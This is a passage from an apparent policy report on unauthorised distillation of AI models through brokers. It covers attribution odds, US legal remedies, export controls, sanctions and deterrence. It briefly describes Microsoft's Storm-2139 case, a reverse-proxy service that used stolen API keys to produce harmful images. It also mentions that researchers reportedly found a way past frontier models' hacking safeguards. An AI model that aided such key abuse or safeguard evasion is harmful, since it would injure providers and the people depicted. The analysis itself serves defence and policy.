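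Prosecutors can publish charges long before they could win a trial. A grand jury needs only probable cause to indict someone and doesn't hear a defence. If the defendant stays in China, the trial may never take place, but anyone charged risks arrest by travelling abroad. Uren gives the example of Xu Zewei, an alleged member of the hacking group Silk Typhoon. Italian authorities arrested him while he was on holiday in Milan and later extradited him to the United States.

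### From clues to a probability

As an invented example, suppose six laboratories are equally likely to have run a campaign. The investigator then finds a clue that is 20 times as likely to appear if laboratory A is responsible as it is if any one of the others is. The probability that A is responsible rises from about 17 per cent to 20/(20 + 5), or 80 per cent. More generally, a clue that favours A by *L* to 1 gives a probability of

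*L* / (*L* + 5)

| Probability that A is responsible | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 to 1 |
| 80% | 20 to 1 |
| 95% | 95 to 1 |
| 99% | 495 to 1 |

To prove who did it in a civil case, the provider needs evidence that favours A by slightly more than 5 to 1. Judges generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, but if a jury wanted to be 99 per cent sure, the prosecutor's evidence would have to be about 100 times as strong, or roughly 500 to 1. Independent clues make this easier to reach because their strengths multiply. A 20-to-1 clue from payment records and a 25-to-1 clue from a watermark would together favour A by 500 to 1.

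These figures assume that the culprit is one of the six. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is someone else, perhaps an unknown data supplier, who would leave the same clue as A. The 20-to-1 clue then makes A only 52 per cent likely to be responsible. A 495-to-1 clue raises this to just 60 per cent, because it fits the supplier as well as it fits A. Finding more clues of the same kind won't help. The investigator needs evidence that would differ if the supplier were responsible, such as an invoice or a training record from A's files.

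### What would the provider have to prove?

An accuser who has identified the culprit must still show that the culprit broke a particular law or promise to win a case. Identity has a different role in each of the likely claims.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim to prove. Providers' terms typically forbid using the answers to train a competing model, and whoever opened the account agreed to them. Identifying that person or organization tells the provider who the other party to the contract is. In the Kestrel example, that party is the taxi driver, or perhaps the station, but not Kestrel, which never agreed to the terms. To hold Kestrel liable, the provider would have to prove that the station was acting as Kestrel's agent, or bring a separate claim that Kestrel knowingly induced somebody else to break the contract.

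The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone who uses a stolen key has no authorisation. The law is less clear about a customer who opens an account, pays the bill and then trains a model on the answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may use a computer don't violate this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

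The provider's case is stronger if it has already banned the customer and told them to stay away. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. In a case like this, a new account is unlawful because the banned customer is behind it, and unless the provider can show that, the account looks like any other customer's.

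A provider suing under this Act can also count the reasonable cost of investigating the offence towards the $5,000 of losses it must show. It might therefore recover part of *m*, the cost of one more identification, but only from a defendant who can be made to pay.

CNAS suggests that using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud, and that payments connected with it could be money laundering. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications. A false name or location could be the deception if the provider would have refused the customer had it known the truth. Having paid the full price might not be a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who wins a contract through a material lie can be guilty even without intending to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a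 court that a model's answers are property, and prove that the particular defendant told the lie or took part in the scheme, not just that someone at Kestrel benefited.

A trade secrets claim could also reach buyers of the data, since it covers anyone who acquires a secret knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means. Kestrel could be liable for buying a station's logs even if it never sent a query. The provider would have to show that Kestrel had the data and what Kestrel knew about its source.

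The provider would have a harder time identifying the trade secret. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people, and American law expressly permits reverse engineering. Reasoning that the provider hides from its customers is a better candidate than the answers they see. The provider could also cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which involved insurance quotes copied from a public website. An appeals court held that copying a huge number of quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

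### Getting a name from a court

A provider that doesn't know whom to sue can still file a complaint in US federal court against unnamed "John Does", and a judge can let it send subpoenas before any defendant has appeared. The provider usually has to show that it has a plausible claim, has already tried to identify the defendant, and is likely to get a name from the subpoena.

In the Kestrel example, the provider could subpoena the companies that issued the cards used for the 380 linked accounts, the host of the station's last server, and any American cloud platform or aggregator that carried the queries. The recipients would normally answer within weeks, but they may first notify the customer, who would then know about the investigation and could object.

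The hosting company can disclose who rents a server, but the Stored Communications Act bars it from answering a civil subpoena with the contents of communications stored there. If the station's database is on one of the American servers that Team Cymru found, Anthropic probably couldn't get the prompts from the host. The FBI could get them with a search warrant if it showed a judge that the server probably contains evidence of a crime. While the FBI prepares its application, it can require the host to preserve the records for 90 days, and it can renew that request.

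Much of the remaining evidence is abroad. Prosecutors can ask a foreign government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but a White House review group found in 2013 that the United States itself took about ten months on average to answer such requests. A request to China would probably take longer, if it succeeded at all. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission.

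Private plaintiffs face similar delays. To deliver a lawsuit to a company in China, they normally have to go through the Chinese justice ministry, which can take many months and sometimes more than a year. This requirement doesn't apply when nobody knows the defendant's address, so judges have let plaintiffs notify unnamed defendants by email or through a website. Notifying an anonymous station can therefore be quicker than notifying a well-known laboratory.

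A provider must file a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Suing a John Doe by then doesn't necessarily preserve the claim, because many federal courts won't let a plaintiff add the real name after the deadline. OpenAI sent Congress its findings about DeepSeek 13 months after it began investigating, which would have used up more than half of the two-year limit.

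If a defendant does appear in court, the provider can demand training records, contracts and internal messages that it can't get any other way. American judges can order a company to produce documents even when a foreign law forbids it. If the company refuses, they can instruct the jury to assume that the documents would have hurt its case. Ignoring such an order would hurt Alibaba, which has American investors and operations. Kestrel could stay away and let the provider win by default, which would leave the provider with a judgment but no records and probably no money.

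### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft has tried this approach against a business much like a transfer station. In July 2024, it discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to generate harmful images with OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and says some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users made the images, including sexual deepfakes of celebrities. The group's service, called "oai reverse proxy", used the stolen keys to send requests to Azure through Cloudflare's network.

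In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, under laws on computer fraud, copyright and racketeering, among others. It filed under seal, so the defendants had no warning. The judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The judge could order the seizure without knowing where any defendant lived, because the site's address ended in .net and the company that runs the .net registry is in Virginia.

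Microsoft made the case public in January 2025, and the group reacted almost immediately. Members speculated in their chat channels about which of them were the John Does. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers and blamed their colleagues, apparently hoping to save themselves.

On 27 February, about ten weeks after filing suit, Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Florida and Illinois but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and other countries.

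The public outcome since then has been modest. CNAS cited the case in June 2026 to illustrate the limits of enforcement against such services, and mentioned no arrests, damages or convictions. Microsoft did disrupt the service, which didn't require knowing anyone's name. It also identified several people in seven months, which is fast for an investigation spanning at least five countries.

An AI company trying to repeat this against an extraction campaign would have some of the same advantages. It could seize a station's website if the address depended on an American registry, and it might find careless operators. But a laboratory's engineers are unlikely to email Anthropic's lawyers to accuse each other. Microsoft also had clear evidence of a wrong, because the keys were stolen from its own customers. And it only had to find the people who ran and used the service, not show that a separate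 company had trained a model on the service's output.

### Is a query an export?

If Commerce added Moonshot to the Entity List, Anthropic might not need a licence to answer Moonshot's queries. CNAS says Commerce doesn't currently treat access to a model through an API as subject to export controls.

Two of the accused companies were already on the list for other reasons. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If Anthropic's findings are right, both still used Claude in 2026. A clearer law might not have prevented this, since Anthropic already refused to sell to Chinese companies.

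Commerce has traditionally held that a foreigner who uses software on an American company's computer has not received an export, as long as the software stays there. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It departed from that position on 12 June 2026, in a letter to Anthropic that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, and Just Security notes that it has done so fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

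The letter reportedly followed concerns that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards on hacking, so it wasn't a response to extraction. But it showed what can happen when a rule depends on who the customer is. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and it turned both models off for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on Fable.

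Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce probably went too far. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. A Claude user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release.

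Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a customer who collects enough answers can reproduce much of the model. The essay compares this with compiled software, which the rules allow companies to give to foreigners in the United States even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The comparison doesn't help a company like Kestrel, which is in another country, because sending a compiled program abroad is an export. The question for Kestrel is whether the answers are controlled technology. The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with the idea that some answers could be, if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. An answer about chip manufacturing might qualify, but two million solved programming tasks mostly wouldn't. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the authority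 for the June letter plausible.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The court may never decide whether it had, because a week later the government lifted the controls on Fable, the model this customer used.

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this authority now. Commerce would still have to decide which models to control. In November, it removed the entry for AI model weights from its list of controlled items, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

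### What Washington has done so far

The White House addressed extraction directly in April 2026 in a memorandum called NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The memorandum commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, and developing good defensive practices. Its only commitment on penalties is to "explore a range of measures". The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments and sent a formal message to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

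Uren thinks these steps are reasonable but resemble the ineffective measures the United States used against 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. The information sharing could still help identify attackers. CNAS wants the NSA to tell AI companies which organisations are behind anonymous accounts, without revealing how it knows. A provider could ban accounts based on such a tip, and the Entity List committee could consider the underlying intelligence. But a provider that sued Kestrel would need evidence it could show to Kestrel's lawyers.

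H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a more formal process in which the State Department regularly assesses extraction campaigns and publishes a list of the organisations responsible. The Entity List committee would have to decide whether to add each of them, and the president could impose blocking sanctions. Officials would still have to identify the company behind a campaign, but the bill would make it harder for them to do nothing afterwards.

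CNAS also recommends that the president declare a national emergency over extraction under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The order would let the government prohibit American companies from providing AI or cloud services to a named company, or block that company's assets entirely. CNAS proposes starting by blocking brokers' assets and denying services to developers, and blocking the developers' assets only if they continue the extraction.

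This approach avoids the argument about exports, because IEEPA covers transactions more broadly. Sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review points out that IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury could respond that it has long read the exception as covering only existing material, whereas a model generates its answers on request.

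An order like this would also make identification more urgent for the providers. The Treasury can fine a company for dealing with a sanctioned party even if the company didn't know who its customer was, although it considers good faith when setting the penalty. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, and Moonshot kept using Claude through false accounts, Anthropic could be violating the sanctions even though it was also the victim. It might then hesitate to keep publishing detailed reports on who has been using its model.

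| Measure | What it would add | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Information sharing and coordination | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | Public list, formal decisions on listing, sanctions | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Authority over remote access | The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June |
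| IEEPA order on extraction | Bans on services, blocked assets | CNAS recommended it in June 2026 |
| Bipartisan guidance bill | Federal advice on defending against extraction | Announced in October 2026 |

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the last of these bills, which would develop guidance rather than punish anyone. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

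The only penalties publicly imposed for extraction itself appear to be account bans and public accusations. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy against distillation. The brokers seem to have escaped penalties. On 23 November, Feldman and colleagues wrote that resellers were still advertising openly and that Washington had the tools to pursue them.

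The accused companies instead face a Commerce rule that requires no proof of extraction. The rule took effect on 19 November and restricts the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre to get a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives in Commerce's units, is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule avoids the legal problem with queries because it controls the delivery of physical chips.

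Losing access to overseas computing could hurt the accused companies considerably. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, doubts that such controls weaken the motive for extraction, arguing that they make Chinese companies more dependent on subsidised domestic chips and so more eager to gain capabilities any way they can. One development zone in Beijing, for example, refunds 40 per cent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 per cent if it doesn't.

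To apply the rule, officials need to know where a company or its parent has its headquarters, which is usually public. They don't have to trace any queries. A Chinese developer that has never used Claude faces the same restriction as Moonshot.

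## Does it help to punish the brokers instead?

Brokers are another target officials could name without tracing queries all the way to a laboratory. A transfer station has to advertise to find buyers, and an investigator can learn what it sells by becoming a customer. In the Kestrel example, the provider identified the station with confidence but could only guess at the developer behind the campaign.

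A penalty against the station might cut off the supply of access, at least for a while. It might also give investigators the station's customer records, or frighten other brokers into finding out who their customers are. These aims can conflict. If an operator sees a raid coming and deletes the database, the police may close the station but lose the customer records.

### Could Washington close the market?

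Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that Washington has the tools to go after the resellers, whom they call part of an "illicit distribution layer". There are far fewer brokers than accounts. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts, so closing the business behind it would have the same effect as banning each account separately. Stations also depend on other companies for servers, payment and advertising space, and some of those companies are American, including GitHub and several hosting firms.

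Punishing brokers is also less likely to cause a diplomatic crisis than punishing the laboratories. In mid-June, according to Uren, Reuters reported that the US government was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List. The government held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Transfer stations, however, probably break Chinese law as well. Qian explains that China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, which most stations skip. The authorities rarely bother the small ones, but a station becomes riskier to run as it grows. Successful operators therefore have a reason to stay small, which makes the market harder to close.

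Uren expects disruption to have a limited effect. On this view, extraction is a by-product of a profitable market serving professors, students and programmers, and sellers will adapt to anything short of a ban on the models themselves. Qian's description of the supply chain supports this. Different businesses supply the accounts, the phone verifications and the payment cards, and almost nobody runs the whole chain. When a station closes, its suppliers and customers remain, and another station can connect them. A newcomer doesn't have to write software either, because most stations run free programs.

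Uren thinks action against named companies is more promising, but doubts that the Trump administration will risk its relations with China to take it. The brokers seem to have escaped penalties so far, so the best evidence on what would happen if they were punished comes from other markets.

### Spam and the three banks

In 2011, researchers asked which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They tried to buy pills, counterfeit software and fake watches from websites advertised in spam. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 reached authorisation, and only 13 banks handled them. *Priceless*, a follow-up by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), reports that three banks served the sites behind more than 95 per cent of the spam in the study.

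A spammer could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank took weeks and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, because banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10 per cent of their sales for 90 to 180 days. If a shop sold $1 million a month, the bank could be holding $600,000 of its money when the account closed. Savage (2013) concluded that shutting down websites was unlikely ever to work, because a new one cost less than the profit it would bring in, and that banks were the major exception.

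A test purchase revealed which bank a shop used, even if the seller's name was unknown. The cost of one more identification, *m*, was therefore roughly the price of a purchase and a complaint. The seller paid far more to replace what it lost. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes the 2011 study's prediction that banks could update a blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks, "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

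Brand owners and card networks soon tried something similar. Visa tightened its rules and raised its fines, and brand owners made undercover purchases so they could report particular merchants. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales operations and their banks for two years. A focused campaign by brand owners sharply reduced card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against online pharmacies closed some of them and pushed others into riskier payment methods, but did not end the trade.

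The pressure didn't work everywhere. When McCoy later traced purchases of counterfeit goods, 97 per cent led to three large Chinese banks, according to WUSF (2016), an American public radio station. The banks closed accounts after complaints, but the sellers came back, often at the same bank and with the same web address. Visa imposed fines of $5,000 to $200,000, but was reluctant to push the banks hard because they gave it access to a huge market. Other sellers turned to what a USENIX (2016) talk summary calls "bullet-proof" card processors, which specialise in keeping such merchants in business. A bottleneck is therefore useful only if the company that controls it is willing to turn away business.

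The IACC reports that *RogueBlock*, an anti-counterfeiting industry programme it started in 2012, has closed more than 5,000 merchant accounts, affecting over 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, which makes payments an attractive target. But the figures count closures, not lost sales, and could include the same returning seller several times.

The comparison with model access fails because customers pay differently. Spam shops needed Western customers' Visa cards, but a transfer station's customers can pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, where an American complaint has little influence.

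It may be more effective to target the payments that stations make to the provider. Some pools of accounts, including one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, paid with virtual cards. The first six digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, so Anthropic could count the issuers behind the accounts it has already banned. If a few issuers supplied most of the cards, it could refuse their cards or complain to Visa, though this would also affect some honest customers with the same kind of card. Nobody has published such a count. Stations that use free credits or stolen keys wouldn't be affected.

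### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A "booter" floods a website or home internet connection with traffic for a few dollars a month. Like transfer stations, booters are mostly small and advertise on Telegram, and some resell capacity from others.

Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, tested what happens when booters can't easily take payments. They monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks in 2014, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them and the money in them. The average life of an account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1. Before the reports, between 70 and 80 per cent of the booters could take PayPal payments at any one time. That share fell to about 50 per cent within two days and later ranged between 10 and 30 per cent.

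Seven booters closed, and most of the others turned to other payment methods such as Bitcoin, which seem to have brought in fewer customers. Keeping up the pressure required constant monitoring, because booters kept opening new payment accounts. They also made the accounts harder to find, for example by giving out payment details only when a customer asked.

Police have more often seized the booters' websites, as the FBI did with 15 of them in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter was soon back at a new address.

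In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two later rounds of seizures, the first much larger than the one in 2018. They combined four sets of attack records with weekly checks on 207 booters, and logged everyone who tried to visit the seized sites.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
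| Median time from buying a new address to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized addresses registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

The December seizures hurt the sellers. Almost half never came back, and those that did had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. But the number of attacks recovered, because the two biggest booters had survived and new small ones opened. Even the temporary fall may overstate the seizures' effect, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

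Nine of the 11 booters that police targeted in May had already lost a site in December. This time they reopened faster once they had a new address, and fewer relied on American companies for their addresses.

Sellers can also keep their customers by advertising somewhere the police haven't touched. Latham (2026), in *The Storefront Loophole*, found Chinese chemical companies advertising on US-registered marketplaces even though the US government had sanctioned or indicted them or seized their websites. Transfer stations could similarly rely on public lists, which Qian says rank them by price and reliability. When a major directory of booters shut down after the December seizures, customers had more trouble finding a replacement booter.

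Six weeks of disruption could matter to a laboratory in a hurry. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter lasted 45 days. If seizures had reduced it by 20 to 40 per cent for six weeks, Alibaba would have lost between 5 and 11 million of its 28.8 million exchanges. But a station that was short of accounts would probably serve its biggest customer first. It could also phone a laboratory with its new address, whereas a booter depends on thousands of strangers finding it again.

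A transfer station is also harder to rebuild than a booter, because it needs a constant supply of accounts from the company it is exploiting, while a booter can rent new servers from anyone. If the police seized a station's database and gave Anthropic the list of accounts, Anthropic could close all of them that day. At the earlier invented price of $40 each, replacing 20,000 accounts would cost $800,000, a much bigger setback than losing a web address.

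### Getting the records before they disappear

Vu and colleagues report that many booter operators erased their logs before reopening. This is the worst outcome for attribution, because investigators lose the evidence while the business continues.

Some police operations did better. In April 2024, German police arrested a booter's operators and seized its databases and servers. That December, an operation against 27 booters identified 300 of their users. Dutch police went further with Hansa, an illegal online market. They secretly monitored it while customers arrived from AlphaBay, a bigger market that authorities had shut down.

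Investigators could try the same with transfer stations by quietly taking over one and then raiding its competitors. If Kestrel's contractor moved to the station they controlled, they could record the contractor's payments and connections along with its queries. But they would also be reading the private conversations of thousands of students and programmers, and Kestrel would keep collecting answers while this went on.

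In the booter study, ten vendors received 97 per cent of the automated requests that still reached seized sites, and many of those requests probably came from resellers. If access to American models is similarly concentrated, a few wholesalers' databases could cover much of the trade. But a wholesaler's records usually show only which station sent a query, so investigators would still need the station's records to find the customer.

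American authorities can sometimes reach a Chinese-run business without China's help. In September 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, which the department's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* describes as a Chinese-language marketplace for cybercriminals. Prosecutors also acted against it, making seizures and freezing $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026).

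It is too early to tell how much this hurt Xinbi. The method would also affect only some transfer stations, since 60 of the 100 Chainalysis surveyed didn't accept cryptocurrency.

### Spyware sellers that move abroad

Brokers may respond to pressure by moving elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on the think tank's map of spyware companies, subsidiaries and investors from 1992 to 2024. The paper found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to escape restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, used a subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel's export controls limited its sales. Founders and staff also tended to reappear at new companies when their old ones attracted attention.

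The map shows that sellers moved, but not how much spyware they would have sold without the restrictions or how long each move delayed them. Moving may also have been harder for them than it would be for a transfer station, because a spyware company needs rare technical skills, while a station needs only free software, a server and some accounts. Many stations are already run from China, where American orders have little force, so they don't need to move.

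The spyware comparison better fits companies that buy openly through foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as export rules allowed. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. A provider that lets a subsidiary buy openly at least has a company name to act on. If the provider refuses, some of that demand may go to brokers who give it a false name.

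### What should the law require of brokers?

The law could punish brokers for knowingly helping with extraction, punish them for failing to check their customers, or require them to keep and hand over records. These rules would affect the cost of finding the customer quite differently.

Prosecutors already pursue companies that knowingly help criminals. In July 2026, a US grand jury indicted three Russians and their "bulletproof" hosting services for helping hackers cause more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. To bring a similar case against a transfer station, prosecutors would have to show that the operator knew what a customer was doing. CloseAI's advertisement for "model distillation training" would help them show this. An operator who just offered cheap access to Claude could reply that they thought their customers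 were programmers.

This rule gives brokers a reason to know as little as possible about their customers. A careful operator would ask for no names and delete its logs every night, which would make the customer more expensive to identify. The main exception is an operator who has been caught and might hand over any remaining records in the hope of a shorter sentence.

If brokers were liable for failing to check their customers, they could not plead ignorance. An aggregator such as OpenRouter would have to find out who was buying instead of relying on the customer's honesty. But a determined buyer can put somebody else's name on the account, as the agent did with the taxi driver in Nairobi. Large networks also use companies as fronts. According to MLex's *A7 Network uses 'constellation' of sub-agents to access financial system, US says*, the US Treasury says that A7, a Russian payments company,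 used hundreds of "sub-agents" so that no sanctioned customer appeared in the payment chain.

Even genuine names don't show which customer sent a particular query. A broker could check every customer's passport, delete its routing logs each night and still comply with the rule.

Requiring brokers to keep records and hand them over would deal with this directly. For each query, the broker would store the time, the customer's key and the provider account it used. For each customer, it would keep one record of who they were and how they paid. It wouldn't need to keep the prompts. At 200 bytes per query, the records for the 20 million queries in the Kestrel example would take up 4 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

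Suppose Kestrel's contractor had used a lawful aggregator with such records. The provider would notice two million variations on one programming prompt, send the aggregator a list of times and accounts, and receive the contractor's name. Of the three rules, only this one clearly lowers *m*, because the provider can request the name instead of investigating. The Stored Communications Act already seems to let an aggregator give a model developer this information, but nothing requires the aggregator to do so.

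The duty would need limits, because an aggregator's customer list would be commercially valuable to Anthropic, which competes with it for the same customers. The law could require a model provider to first show its evidence of extraction to a judge or an independent examiner, and could limit disclosure to the names connected to the suspicious queries. It could also let brokers delete the records after a year or two.

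If the contractor turned out to be another reseller, the provider would have to repeat the request. If there are three brokers in a row, and each has a 90 per cent chance of having accurate records, the provider has about a 73 per cent chance of reaching the real customer. The search also ends if any broker refuses to answer.

The Atlantic Council proposes requiring resellers and business customers to disclose who owns them, all the way down the chain. Providers could support this by selling only to brokers that agree by contract to keep records and to demand the same of any reseller they supply. A transfer station in Beijing would ignore the requirement, but no lawful broker could then knowingly supply it, so it would have to get all its access through false or stolen accounts.

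A record-keeping duty works best with identity checks, since accurate logs are of limited use if every name in them is false. Penalties for knowingly helping attackers would still be necessary for brokers that refuse to do either.

### Customers who run their own router

Customers can avoid all three rules by running the routing software on their own computers, where no third party keeps a record. Prosecuting stations would encourage this by making the access they sell more expensive and less reliable. Mandatory checks would drive away customers who can't or won't prove who they are, including some honest ones. A record-keeping duty would mainly drive away customers who don't want anyone to connect them to their queries, such as those running extraction campaigns.

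A laboratory could make the change much more easily than a student could. The software is free, and the laboratory has engineers to run it. It would still have to buy accounts, but 400 at $40 each would cost only $16,000.

The investigator would lose the broker's records but see the traffic more clearly. When Kestrel's queries went through the transfer station, each of the 400 accounts sent 50,000 queries, nine in ten of them from other customers. If Kestrel ran 400 accounts of its own, each would send 5,000 queries, all programming tasks, and the provider would find these accounts much more easily. If one of them revealed an office network address or an engineer's username, the provider would not have to work out which of the station's customers it belonged to.

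The harm to attribution therefore depends on which broker the customer leaves. If Kestrel left a lawful aggregator with complete records, the provider would lose its quickest way to identify it, but if Kestrel left a station that deletes its database at the first sign of trouble, the provider would lose very little and might be better off.

This is a reason to put pressure on transfer stations while keeping the burden on lawful aggregators light. If aggregators had to demand a passport for every $20 account, many honest customers would also start running their own routers. Some already have good reasons to do so. For example, a law firm may not want a middleman to see its clients' documents. A provider therefore couldn't treat a private router as evidence of extraction.

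## Do penalties deter when identification is uncertain?

A laboratory choosing between a broker, its own router and no extraction will compare what it expects to gain with what it might lose. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, applied this kind of reasoning to crime in general. A government decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender. It also decides the size and form of the punishment.

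Applied to extraction, the model implies that a penalty deters a company that cares only about its average profit if

chance of detection × chance of attribution × reach × penalty > gain

Reach is the chance that a government or court punishes a company once somebody has identified it. This chance depends on political will as well as legal power.

Suppose a provider notices 90 per cent of campaigns and identifies the company behind 60 per cent of those, and the government punishes 10 per cent of the companies identified. A campaign then leads to punishment 5.4 per cent of the time, so to deter it, the penalty has to be more than 1/0.054, or about 18.5, times the gain. If Kestrel, the invented developer, expected a net gain of $20 million from a campaign, the penalty would have to exceed about $370 million.

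| Change | Chance of punishment | Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Penalty for a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 18.5 | $370 million |
| Perfect detection | 6% | 16.7 | $333 million |
| Perfect attribution | 9% | 11.1 | $222 million |
| Reach doubled to 20% | 10.8% | 9.3 | $185 million |
| Perfect attribution and doubled reach | 18% | 5.6 | $111 million |

Doubling reach lowers the required penalty more than perfect attribution does. Perfect attribution would divide the penalty by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, while doubling reach would divide it by two and perfect reach would divide it by ten. Low reach therefore limits the value of cheaper identification. If reach is zero, identifying the culprit adds nothing to the penalty's deterrent effect, even if identification is free.

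Better attribution can still determine whether a penalty deters a company, because no penalty can take more than the company has to lose. If the United States could cost Kestrel at most $250 million, no American penalty would deter it under the conditions in the first row of the table, but a penalty within that limit would if attribution were perfect.

The calculation is also different for public naming, which an accuser can do without a court or ministry. Reach is then close to 1, and attribution becomes the main limit on deterrence. Being named would have to cost Kestrel only 1.9 times its gain to deter it, or 1.1 times with perfect attribution. But 1.9 times the gain is still $37 million, and a week of bad press may cost much less.

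### Does certainty matter more than severity?

Research on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, as Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence. This differs from Becker's formula, in which doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment.

Several of the studies Nagin trusts most examined sudden increases in punishment. Offenders in Florida face much heavier penalties once they turn 18, but offending barely changed at that age. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

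In a randomised trial, people with overdue court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a nearly certain and imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. Nagin points out that certainty worked here because people wanted to avoid jail. In *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge Blog, 2025), two criminologists object more generally that most research studies certainty by itself, although every punishment also has some severity and some delay. Becker's formula multiplies certainty by severity, so it at least accounts for the fact that a penalty of zero deters nobody, even when it is certain.

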